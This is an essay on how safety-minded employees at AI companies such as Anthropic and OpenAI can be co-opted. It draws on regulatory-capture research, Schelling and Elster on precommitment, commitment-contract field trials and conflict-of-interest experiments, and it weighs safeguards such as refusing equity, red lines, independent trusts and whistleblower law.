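# Personal precommitments and structural safeguards against insider co-optation in AI companies

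## What insider co-optation is, and how to tell whether a safeguard has worked

Insider co-optation happens when someone who joined an organisation to change or check it comes to serve its interests instead. This is an old worry in politics and business regulation, and it now extends to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, took their jobs because they thought the technology was dangerous and hoped to make it safer from inside. They now receive salaries, and often shares, from companies that make money by building it. A few of these people, and the companies themselves, have set up safeguards against their own priorities changing later.

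The sociologist Philip Selznick brought the word "co-optation" into the study of organisations with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a book about how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency, took local interests into its decision-making. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a line of research on organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power goes back to that book. In Selznick's account, leaders start the process by bringing in people who might otherwise oppose them, but critics at AI companies often choose to join. Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, call such people "tempered radicals": they are committed to their organisation and also to a cause that may be at odds with its culture. Feeling torn is normal in that position and doesn't mean they have been co-opted.

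People can also be co-opted without changing their beliefs. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) described what happened to the doubters he had known while working as an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, objected to escalating the war, his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked for his views. Ball felt he had fought for the right side, the others felt they had given him a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Other doubters went to work on public relations, because their doubts made them good at soothing critics. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on it. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

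### Telling co-optation from honest persuasion

People also change their minds for good reasons. A researcher who arrives convinced that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release should become less convinced if two years of careful tests fail to find the danger. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) asks why American bank regulators sided so often with the banks before the crash of 2008. It treats influence through argument and evidence as fair, but not influence that works because a regulator sees a bank's people as her own kind, looks up to them or knows them socially, even if she sincerely believes the bank's position is right. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. When an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you,"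 although he worked for the bank's regulator.

Applying the distinction to a particular person is much harder. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part had been separating this kind of capture from "plain old ideology", and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. AI companies present the same difficulty. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post on Anthropic's history, Dario Amodei, one of the company's founders, wanted it in 2022 to build models close to the state of the art without racing ahead of others. By February 2026 Anthropic was worth $380 billion. An employee who approved of the modest plan and also approves of the very large company may have been swayed by evidence, money or friends, and quite possibly couldn't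 say which.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) proposes a standard of proof for claims that an industry has captured its regulator. Anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in a way that could be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Weaker evidence makes capture plausible but does not prove it. The first two requirements apply fairly easily to insiders, since we can ask what a person joined to do and whether their conduct has moved away from it. The requirement of intent fits badly, because a well-paid employee with good friends at work may stop objecting without anybody having planned it.

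Accountants have to judge companies that pay them. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022) explains that, under their international ethics code, an accountant must ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would consider a threat to their judgement acceptable. This test relies on circumstances that other people can examine, rather than on whether the accountant feels unbiased. We can judge safeguards at AI companies in the same way. Nobody can audit a researcher's motives, but outsiders can often find out whether people kept to a rule when someone powerful wanted them to break it.

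### The routes

Money is the most obvious route to co-optation. An employee who owns shares gains when the company does, and loses money if their own warning delays a product. Friendship and status work more slowly. Thomson admitted to feeling considerable dignity when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove", and Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that working long hours among colleagues on similar pay makes anyone likely to lose perspective. People can also be co-opted through dependence on access, which Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An official keeps quiet about today's issue to have influence over tomorrow's, and does not resign in protest because resigning would end that influence. Fear of dismissal is another route. Managers can tell a safety researcher to do work they never signed up for, and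 the researcher, Ellen writes, can "abide, or get fired".

The accountants' code lists similar threats under its own names. Self-interest and intimidation are self-explanatory. Acowtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, written for students, describes familiarity as the danger that a long or close relationship will make an accountant "too sympathetic" to a client's or employer's interests. Advocacy is the danger of promoting the employer's position until objectivity suffers, which is roughly what happened to the doubters whom the White House put on public relations. The code also names self-review, the difficulty of judging one's own earlier work, which giving up shares does nothing to reduce. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, makes the same point about AI in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that people who have put a great deal of time into building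 something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about what might go wrong with it.

### Some corporate terms

Equity is ownership of part of a company, and technology companies give it to employees as a large part of their pay. It usually vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages, often over about four years, and someone who leaves early forfeits the rest. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025.

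A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. Saunders says OpenAI used these agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative, kept the agreements secret from current staff, and refused to negotiate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was the internal panel that advised on whether a model was safe enough to release. According to Saunders, the company could dismiss a member who dissented, then press that person into signing away the right to tell the public or the government why.

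### The five devices

1. Giving up equity is a defence against money. A person declines shares, sells them or pledges them away, so that a finding against the company does not also cost them a fortune. A commenter made the case for it under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was taking a job at the company: someone who evaluates the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe.

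2. A red line is a condition, stated in advance, under which a person or company says it will refuse, stop or leave. The idea is to write it down before friendship and the wish to keep access have had time to do their work, and to publish it so that other people can compare it with later conduct. Saunders wants companies that believe they are in a race to set down when they would stop racing. The Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic ties its safeguards to the capabilities of its models, is a company's version of the device.

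3. Independent boards and trusts put important decisions in the hands of people who own no shares and do not spend their days in the office, as a defence against both money and friendship. Saunders treats the presence of somebody without a conflict of interest as the bare minimum for any high-risk decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no Anthropic equity, elects a majority of the company's board.

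4. Legal protection for whistleblowers is a defence against fear of dismissal. The law forbids an employer to punish staff who report a danger, and may also override contracts that would keep them silent. California has had such provisions for AI developers in force since January 2026, under a law known as SB 53.

5. A term limit caps a person's total time in a post, which a fixed term does not do if the holder can renew it. The purpose is to move people on before they grow too close to those they oversee, and somebody with a certain leaving date also has less access to protect. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the older such a body gets, the more it tends to take the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that scholars have quoted this for decades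 as proof of capture, when it proves only what one interested man predicted.

A person can give up equity or publish a red line alone, though companies publish red lines too. Founders or shareholders must write boards, trusts and term limits into a company's governing documents, and a legislature must enact whistleblower protection. A precommitment is a step that makes a later change of mind difficult or impossible, and these devices differ in how strongly they commit people and in who can undo them. Someone who has turned down shares usually can't get them back at the old price, but someone who has published a red line can rewrite it at any time and suffer only embarrassment. A company's executives may have the power to amend a policy that restrains them, whereas they can lobby against a statute but cannot repeal it.

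### When a device counts as tested

Most safeguards look sound until they come under pressure. A safeguard counts as tested only if someone with power wanted the opposite result and keeping to it meant losing money, a job or a valuable ally, or delaying a product. A board that approves a launch it would have approved anyway has not used its independence. A researcher who turns down shares in a company that soon collapses has given up nothing. There are four possible verdicts on a safeguard.

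- Held: someone with power pushed against the device, keeping to it had a cost, and people kept to it in substance.
- Bent: people kept to the device in form but weakened it in substance, for instance by redefining a threshold shortly before the company would have crossed it.
- Gave way: those with power overrode, removed or ignored the device and got the result it was there to prevent.
- Untested: no such conflict has arisen, or none that outsiders can establish.

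George Ball's position in the Johnson administration is a good example of bending. He could still object, but his colleagues no longer had to take notice.

Safeguards can be bent to different degrees, and some bending is tolerable. Carpenter and Moss make a similar distinction for regulators. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. Carpenter and Moss think weak capture may be fairly common and is no reason to scrap an agency. A bent safeguard may likewise be worth keeping and repairing, unless it now does more for the company's reputation than for safety.

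The verdicts on whether a safeguard worked depend on what people did, regardless of what happened afterwards. Kwak warns against judging a policy directly by its results, and gives the example of a football team that gambles on a short-yardage play and fails, but may still have made the right call. A safeguard therefore counts as having worked when a board stands firm, even if the board turns out to have been mistaken. If people ignore a red line, the safeguard has failed even when no harm follows.

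### Two traps

A safeguard may get credit for what something else did. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar problem with the US workplace standard for cotton dust. Large textile firms had stopped pressing to change it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. But a rule can also last through inertia, because American lawmaking makes any change difficult, or because the public likes it. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the book, adds that the public's interest and the industry's sometimes coincide. Other causes can likewise make a safeguard look effective when it wasn't. When an AI company delays a model, its published policy may be the reason, or the model may not have been ready to sell. Saunders writes that OpenAI took steps to undo its non-disparagement arrangements only after they had come to light and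 the company was under heavy pressure from inside and outside. The credit for that belongs to publicity, not to any of the company's own structures. The most informative cases are the few in which a safeguard favored one course of action and commercial interest, public opinion and the law all favored the opposite.

Successes inside a company may also be invisible to outsiders. Saunders was at OpenAI when it was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts the dangers of AI models into levels up to "Critical". The first draft, he writes, did not commit the company to withholding a model it knew was at that level, and a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the two highest levels unless the risk could be reduced, and OpenAI made the promise. An outsider would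 have seen only the finished document. Saunders was still uneasy, since the chief executive could overrule the advisory group, and many or all of those who had spoken up later left. Less dramatic influence is even harder to see. One answer to the forum question *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* suggests that engineers take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried, and that insiders can build up a paper trail of concerns for later use. A reply to Ellen's post claims more broadly that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so one persuasive person who is worried shifts everyone's beliefs a little.

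Any of this may be true. Thomson allowed that matters might have got worse faster had Ball kept silent. But a person in the effectiveness trap would also tell themselves "I am preventing worse", and would believe it. So an invisible success should count only if there is evidence for it, such as a document, a witness prepared to give details, or a decision that changed after the objection. Without such evidence, the verdict has to be "untested" rather than "gave way". Some bias in the public record is probably unavoidable, because people who lost an argument and resigned are freer to describe it than people who won one and stayed.

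## What theory and experiments say about binding oneself and about conflicts of interest

Anyone who turns down shares or publishes a red line is planning for a time when they may want something different. Economists and philosophers developed the theory of such precommitments with smokers, dieters and late sleepers in mind, but it also fits a researcher who worries about how three years at an AI company will change her. Economists have since tested parts of the theory by offering people contracts that bind them. Other researchers have tested how much a stake in an outcome changes what people honestly believe, which bears on whether the researcher would notice the change in herself.

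### Rival selves

The economist Thomas Schelling began *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*, in which three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab knows what is coming and begs them to stop, but they ignore him. When the story resumes, he shows no sign of resenting it. In a milder and more familiar case, someone puts the alarm clock across the room as a precaution against what they will do when they are sleepy.

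Schelling distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight will normally book a hotel room with a television. Schelling's traveller also expects to want the film, and for that reason asks for a room without one. He wants to settle the matter now because he knows he will choose differently when the time comes. Schelling described such a person as a succession of selves, each in control for part of the time, with nobody above them to weigh their wishes fairly.

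In another paper, *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, he listed ways of coping, such as letting somebody else hold your car keys, keeping no liquor in the house, and submitting to surveillance. All three have counterparts in AI companies. Founders can give an independent board the power to stop a release. An employee can decline shares to avoid temptation, or publish a red line so that others can watch for a breach.

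Unlike the conditions in Schelling's examples, co-optation may never wear off. A man who asks a friend to take his keys when he is drunk will be sober by morning, and the friend can explain himself then. An employee who has come to share the company's outlook may hold it for the rest of her life, and will not be grateful to anyone who held her to her old one. Schelling noted that the law mostly guards against rash decisions by imposing a delay, such as a second reading of a bill. A delay of a few weeks protects against a passing mood, but not against a change in outlook that took three years.

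It is also hard to say which self deserves help. Schelling sided with the self that sets the alarm, then admitted he wasn't impartial: "I write only when I am awake." A newcomer who thinks of her future self as corrupt is in a similar position, because her future self can't reply and may know more than she does.

The political theorist Jon Elster took his main example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. If he begs for release, they are to tie him tighter. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster treats this as an exception to the sound rule that people want more options, such as more money or a wider choice of jobs. Somebody gains from having fewer options only in special circumstances.

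Many writers have extended the idea to politics, describing a constitution as a nation tying itself to the mast. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who pointed to the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel. These kings were worshipped as gods, yet could not repeal a law once they had made it. Elster came to doubt the comparison, because people who write constitutions are often binding others, such as their rivals or the next generation. Spinoza's own example supports the doubt. Courtiers who want to be rid of Daniel persuade King Darius to sign a decree that Daniel is sure to break. The king then wants to save Daniel but cannot revoke the decree, so he has him thrown to the lions.

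Elster's doubt applies to companies too. A researcher's private resolution binds only the researcher, but founders who set up a trust or a term limit mainly bind later executives and investors. We should therefore ask whom each corporate safeguard binds.

### What a binding device needs

Four things made Ulysses' plan work, and an employee's commitment needs all of them.

A commitment needs a trigger that other people can verify. Ulysses' crew could see for themselves when the ship was near the island, so they didn't have to rely on his opinion of the danger. An employee who promises to leave "if the company becomes reckless" lets her later self decide what counts as reckless. If she instead promises to leave if the company releases a model that failed its own safety test, outsiders can check whether that has happened, provided that the company publishes the results.

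Ulysses also could not break the ropes that tied him to the mast. Few arrangements between adults make an action physically impossible. Most only penalize it, so the penalty for breaking a commitment has to outweigh what the person will expect to gain when she is tempted to break it. A penalty that seems severe to a newcomer on her first salary may be trivial to her after a few well-paid years.

The best person to enforce a commitment you make to yourself is someone who loses by releasing you from it. Schelling was struck that nobody can make a legally binding promise to himself. The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. A guest at a weight-loss clinic can't sign away his right to leave, either. He can agree to pay the clinic only if it succeeds in keeping him, but he can't sue it for letting him go. A young man who wants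 discipline does better to join the army, which will hold him to his contract because it needs soldiers for its own reasons.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) models a person who remembers his past motives poorly and so judges his willpower by what he has done. Each lapse sets a precedent that makes another more likely, and wanting to avoid that can be enough to sustain a personal rule when nobody else is watching. I expect this to work much better for dieting than for resigning. A dieter tests the rule several times a day, whereas an employee may reach her red line only once in her career, with no record of earlier successes to protect.

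Finally, the wax in his crew's ears stopped Ulysses from renegotiating. The crew were loyal and took his orders, so they would probably have untied him if they could have heard him. Friends who agree to hold someone to a promise might also give in when he asks them to. Schelling asked whether we may keep our promise to restrain a man who now expressly releases us from it, and he did not find the answer obvious.

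### A resolution to quit

Some invented numbers show how large a penalty has to be, and how easily it can fail. Suppose a safety researcher joins a company and resolves to quit if it ever releases a model that failed the company's own safety test. Counting everything she cares about, including pay, friends and conscience, on the day she joins she values leaving after such a release at $500,000 and staying at $300,000, so she would leave.

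The release happens in her third year. By now she has unvested shares, a promotion and close friends on the team, and she values staying at $900,000. She is also less alarmed than she used to be, and values leaving at only $300,000. Without a penalty she stays, because staying is worth $600,000 more to her. A penalty for staying therefore has to exceed that difference:

penalty > value of staying − value of leaving = $900,000 − $300,000 = $600,000

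Suppose that when she joined, she signed a contract that makes her pay $700,000 if she stays. Staying is now worth $200,000 to her and leaving is worth $300,000, so she quits, as she once wanted to.

A vague trigger weakens the contract. If the chance that anyone could prove the model failed its test is only three in four, a $700,000 penalty has an expected cost of $525,000, and she stays. The penalty would have to exceed $800,000 to make her leave. Her employer can also weaken the contract. If keeping her is worth $300,000 to the company, it can offer her a $250,000 bonus, which raises the value of staying to $450,000. Even with a trigger that nobody could dispute, the penalty would have to exceed $900,000 to outweigh the largest bonus the company would pay.

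A waiver does far more damage. Suppose the $700,000 would go to a friend who can cancel the contract and who gets nothing if the researcher quits. She offers him $100,000 to cancel it. Both are better off if he accepts, because he gets $100,000 and staying is still worth $800,000 to her, compared with $300,000 for leaving. Raising the penalty to $7 million changes nothing, because she will never have to pay it. The friend could hold out for more, but not for more than $600,000, since staying is worth only that much more to her than leaving. A kind friend would cancel the contract for free, and if she can waive the penalty herself, no penalty is large enough to bind her.

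She could reduce the temptation instead of raising the penalty. If $500,000 of the value of staying came from shares, and she had refused them at the start, staying would be worth $400,000 and any penalty above $100,000 would be enough. Refusing shares also leaves less to renegotiate, because she has already done it by the time her wishes change.

### Binding oneself in ignorance

By her third year, the researcher may have learned that the safety test is badly designed and that failing it means little. A contract could still force her to resign, despite what she had learned since signing it. Schelling saw no reason to assume that enforceable promises are good for people in general, since people might tie themselves up in "all kinds of regrettable contracts".

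How much this matters depends on how likely she is to change her mind for good reasons. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of that, and that resigning would then be a mistake costing her $600,000. In the other 70% of cases she has been co-opted, and resigning is worth $200,000 by her original values. The expected value of binding herself is then 0.7 × $200,000 − 0.3 × $600,000 = −$40,000, so she would do better not to sign.

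An escape clause can reverse the result. Suppose a clause lets her out in 80% of the cases where she has good reasons and 20% of the cases where she has been co-opted. The contract still makes her resign in most of the cases where she should, and the expected value becomes 0.7 × 0.8 × $200,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × $600,000, or $76,000. But if the clause lets her out 80% of the time in both cases, the value falls to minus $32,000. An escape clause is worth having only if it is harder to use for bad reasons than for good ones.

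One way to make an exit clause harder to abuse is to require people to use it in public. A researcher who has promised to leave if a release crosses her red line could also promise that, if she stays, she will publish the original red line, the evidence that changed her mind, and an explanation of why that evidence would have persuaded her on the day she joined. This is fairly easy to write for somebody who has learned that a test was faulty, but harder for somebody who has simply grown comfortable and whose former allies will read it. The requirement can fail, because clever people can write good reasons for almost anything, and company secrecy may prevent an honest person from publishing her evidence. It also deters little if nobody is paying attention. Still, an embarrassing exit is better than one with no consequences, and it spares people from having to choose between a rigid promise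 and none.

### Who accepts a binding contract, and who keeps it

In the best-known field trial, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao and surveyed 1,777 of its current or former clients. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that stayed locked until a date the client had picked or until the balance reached a sum the client had picked. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

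After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. That was only about $8, but it was roughly 81% of their initial savings. The statistical evidence for this average difference is fairly weak, and it is weaker still against a second comparison group, whom the bank's marketers had visited and encouraged to save in their existing accounts. But clients in the offer group were clearly more likely than those in either other group to have increased their savings at all.

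Opening an account did not prove commitment. A year later, half of the 202 accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and *Count on Commitment*, by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that just one in nine people made regular deposits. Ashraf and colleagues also point out a loophole in the lock. A client who had promised to save a certain sum could borrow the missing part for five minutes, show the bank the full amount and withdraw everything, though they found no sign that anyone did. The rules for early withdrawal were well designed. A client could take money out for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but had to produce a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. Nobody made such a withdrawal in the first six months. An AI researcher who has honestly changed her mind has no such document, so an exit for her would have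 to rely on readers' judgment.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to test a harsher contract, meant to help people quit smoking. They recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, at random, an account that took deposits for six months and allowed no withdrawals. Account holders then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. This contract had a checkable trigger, a penalty, an outside enforcer and little room to bargain.

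Only 83 smokers (11%) signed. But in surprise tests after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of over a third. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, cautions that nobody knows how much of this effect came from the money and how much from the bank employees who called each week to collect it. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they had roles at stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

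About two thirds of those who signed failed the test anyway. Those who passed had deposited about 1,080 pesos on average, and those who failed about 277, or less than $6. Giné and colleagues warn that the larger deposits may not have caused the higher success rate, since the smokers chose their own deposits and the more determined ones may have deposited more. But the difference fits the arithmetic of the quitting example. People who set their own penalty can set it too low to change their behavior, and may do so because they suspect they will have to pay it.

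The most consistent result is that few people accept offers to bind themselves. Karlan and Zinman (2014) analysed 10,000 door-to-door offers of a commitment savings account in *Price and Control Elasticities of Demand for Savings* and found that 23% of people accepted. Acceptance was about 4% among smokers who would have had to take their deposits to the bank themselves. People accept smaller restraints more readily. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework, though not always the best ones.

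Of the few smokers who signed, 74% had predicted beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. If AI staff behave similarly, those who volunteer for restraints will tend to be the ones already determined to resist co-optation, and a company can't infer much about the others from them. A rule that applies to everyone in a given role avoids this problem.

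Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi invited American employees to commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Anyone could cancel at any time by filling in a form, but, as Ashraf and colleagues recount, most never did, and their savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. Inertia kept them in the scheme, as a penalty does in other schemes. For an employee who has committed to leave if her company crosses a red line, inertia works against the commitment, because doing nothing means staying. It would help her only if leaving were the default, as it is for somebody whose post ends on a fixed date.

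### How a stake in the outcome changes judgement

All of this assumes that the researcher will recognise when the company crosses her red line. Experiments on conflicts of interest give some reason to doubt that she will.

In the most thorough series of experiments, one person plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and another plays the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knows the other has read them. Each privately predicts what a real judge awarded after seeing the same material, with a small reward for accuracy, and then they try to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in earlier rounds, people playing the motorcyclist predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as people playing the driver. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the difference could not have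 come from the players' prior opinions.

A 1995 version varied whether players learned their roles before or after reading the evidence. The reasoning, according to Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, was that people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they had already made. Pairs who learned their roles before reading did settle less often. This suggests that staff at an AI company should decide what would count as a worrying test result before they see the result, and ideally before they have any stake in it.

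Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias, using 98 business students in 49 pairs. They told half the pairs that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle within half an hour, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions shrank from about $21,800 to $4,700. In earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

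Reading a great deal about co-optation may therefore not make an employee any safer. Writing out the case against one's own side looks more promising, with two reservations. The experiment measured whether people agreed with each other, not whether they were right. It also required the biased people to do the writing themselves, whereas the Johnson administration left the objections to George Ball, so his colleagues never had to write them.

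Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory. Players who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success because the effect was in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. The bias probably exists, but the early studies seem to have exaggerated its size.

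Evidence from real professionals supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving ideas of fairness. Spamann (2024) notes that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their own side too. But lawyers partly choose which side to work for. The same difficulty arises in explaining why AI company staff are more relaxed about AI than outside critics, since the job may have made them relaxed or they may have taken it because they already were.

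Auditors are a closer comparison, because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. After a series of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction", which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Three of the same researchers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, later reported experiments on such conflicts in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). People's judgements shifted easily when they were affiliated with somebody who had an interest in the answer, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they were saying.

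That last result matters for AI companies because employees who believe their own biased assessments will repeat them in a confidential survey or an honest conversation with a friend. Those methods would reveal a different opinion only if the employees had been tactful in public. Rewarding accuracy may not be enough either. It is safer to remove the employees' interest in the outcome or give the decision to someone who doesn't share it.

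Disclosure is a less demanding remedy, but a weaker one. An employee who assesses a model's risks could state at the top of the report that she owns shares in the company, and leave readers to allow for it. In an abstract reproduced by Decision Science News, Daylian Cain, Don Moore and George Loewenstein report that disclosure can increase bias, because advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel morally licensed to give slanted advice. Readers also have trouble correcting for the bias. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a review of the research, points to anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later estimates towards it even when people have reason to distrust it. Outsiders still need to know who owns what, if only to decide whose judgement to seek, but declaring her shares doesn't make an employee more independent.

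### From one dollar to a fortune

In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money to the players. At that rate, the $600,000 that tempts the researcher to stay would come to $60. The negotiations lasted half an hour, and the players had no need to work together afterwards. The smokers risked more, about a fifth of a month's income on average, but only for six months. AI company staff may have millions of dollars at stake over several years, among people who have become their closest friends.

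A fortune and a career may well bias someone's judgement more than a few dollars and an assigned role do, but the experiments can't establish this. High stakes also bring lawyers, outside scrutiny and more careful thought, and nobody can extrapolate safely from an effect that shrank so much on replication. There is also little reason to expect experience to correct the bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that disputants would have to lose in court many times before they blamed their own judgement rather than the judge's. A researcher who wrongly calls a model safe may get no correction at all, because most unsafe decisions do not end in disaster.

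The commitment trials tested whether a contract could help people do what they already wanted to do. A smoker who relapses usually still wants to quit and knows that he has failed. Co-optation changes what people want, so we can't learn from these trials how a person behaves once she thinks her old red line was naive. She may pay the penalty with a clear conscience, or work hard to have it lifted.

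AI companies could use their own records to study how money affects judgement. When a company's share price jumps, employees who do the same work but joined a few months apart can end up with shares of very different value, largely by luck. Comparing their assessments of the same models would be a better test than comparing people who accepted shares with people who refused them, because those two groups differed from the start.

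## Giving up equity: who did it, what it cost and what followed

AI companies usually pay the people who judge whether a new model is safe partly in shares, which will probably lose value if the company holds the model back. Adam Scholl objected to this in a short forum post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024). He writes that people concerned about AI used to debate elaborate schemes, such as locking an AI in a box and letting it only answer questions, but that the companies have since neglected the far simpler step of paying cash to the people who must warn of danger.

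Suppose an evaluator owns $4 million of her employer's shares, and reporting that a model is too dangerous to release would lower the share price by 5%. Writing the report would cost her $200,000. A colleague with the same total pay, all in cash, would lose nothing for writing the same report.

This proposal is modest. Other employees keep their shares, and the evaluators need not earn less. The company changes the contract, so nobody has to volunteer, which matters because few of the savers and smokers in the commitment trials accepted an offer to bind themselves. One reader replied to Scholl that the change looks easy, so seeing which companies make it would be revealing. But evaluators mostly advise the chief executives and boards who make the decisions, and Anthropic's founders own far more of the company than any evaluator does. Cash pay might only make the evaluators' reports more honest,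 while the boss who receives them still has billions of dollars at stake.

### Objections and replies

Anthropic can now afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Start-ups pay in shares because they are short of cash, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company published before listing on the stock market, puts its money on hand at $131 billion. Replacing $1 million of shares a year for each of 200 evaluators would use about 0.15% of that each year.

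The evaluators themselves might lose more. Investors in Anthropic's spring 2026 funding round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), and the public paid $83 in November. Anyone paid only in cash would have missed a 41% gain in about half a year. If evaluation becomes the only job at the company that never makes anyone rich, good researchers may choose to work on making models more capable instead. A company could offset this with higher cash pay or with units in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, though AI companies now make up a good deal of that market. Scholl would also like influential staff to sell their other AI stocks, but concedes that this is hard to do.

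The fullest argument over the remaining objections took place under Joe Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic, where Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable accepting shares. An Anthropic employee who owns shares answered first and said they had never noticed themselves thinking about the shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The auditing experiments support this point, since participants seemed to believe their own biased judgements. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical but stood by the claim.

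The same employee thought other pressures were much stronger, such as a secure, high-status job, friends at work, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. That may well be right, but it is a reason to guard against those pressures too, as another commenter said, rather than a reason to keep the shares. Shares also exert pressure that a salary doesn't, because if a launch slips by three months, an evaluator's shares can lose value the same afternoon while her salary stays the same.

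Someone else suggested that anyone whom money could sway was wrong for the job. Scholl replied that nobody can yet measure the risks of AI well, so it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision puts lives at stake, and honourable people are prone to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, because integrity protects an evaluator well against a bribe but less well when she could reasonably read a test result either way.

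One argument for holding shares is that a warning is more persuasive when it costs the speaker money. An employee who owns stock can tell colleagues that she will suffer from a delay as much as they will. A commenter who liked this argument thought it worked only inside the company. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many assume that talk of human extinction is good for business.

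Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing shares would do much to remove it, but he decided to accept them anyway. He wrote that the sums were too large to turn down casually, partly because of what he could donate, but also because he valued security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff the same value in cash is a very different policy from expecting them to take a large pay cut on principle. He promised to keep thinking about it, and to sell or give up the shares if his role or his view of the downsides changed. His openness makes the conflict easier for others to monitor, but the plan relies on his own future judgement, which the shares could bias.

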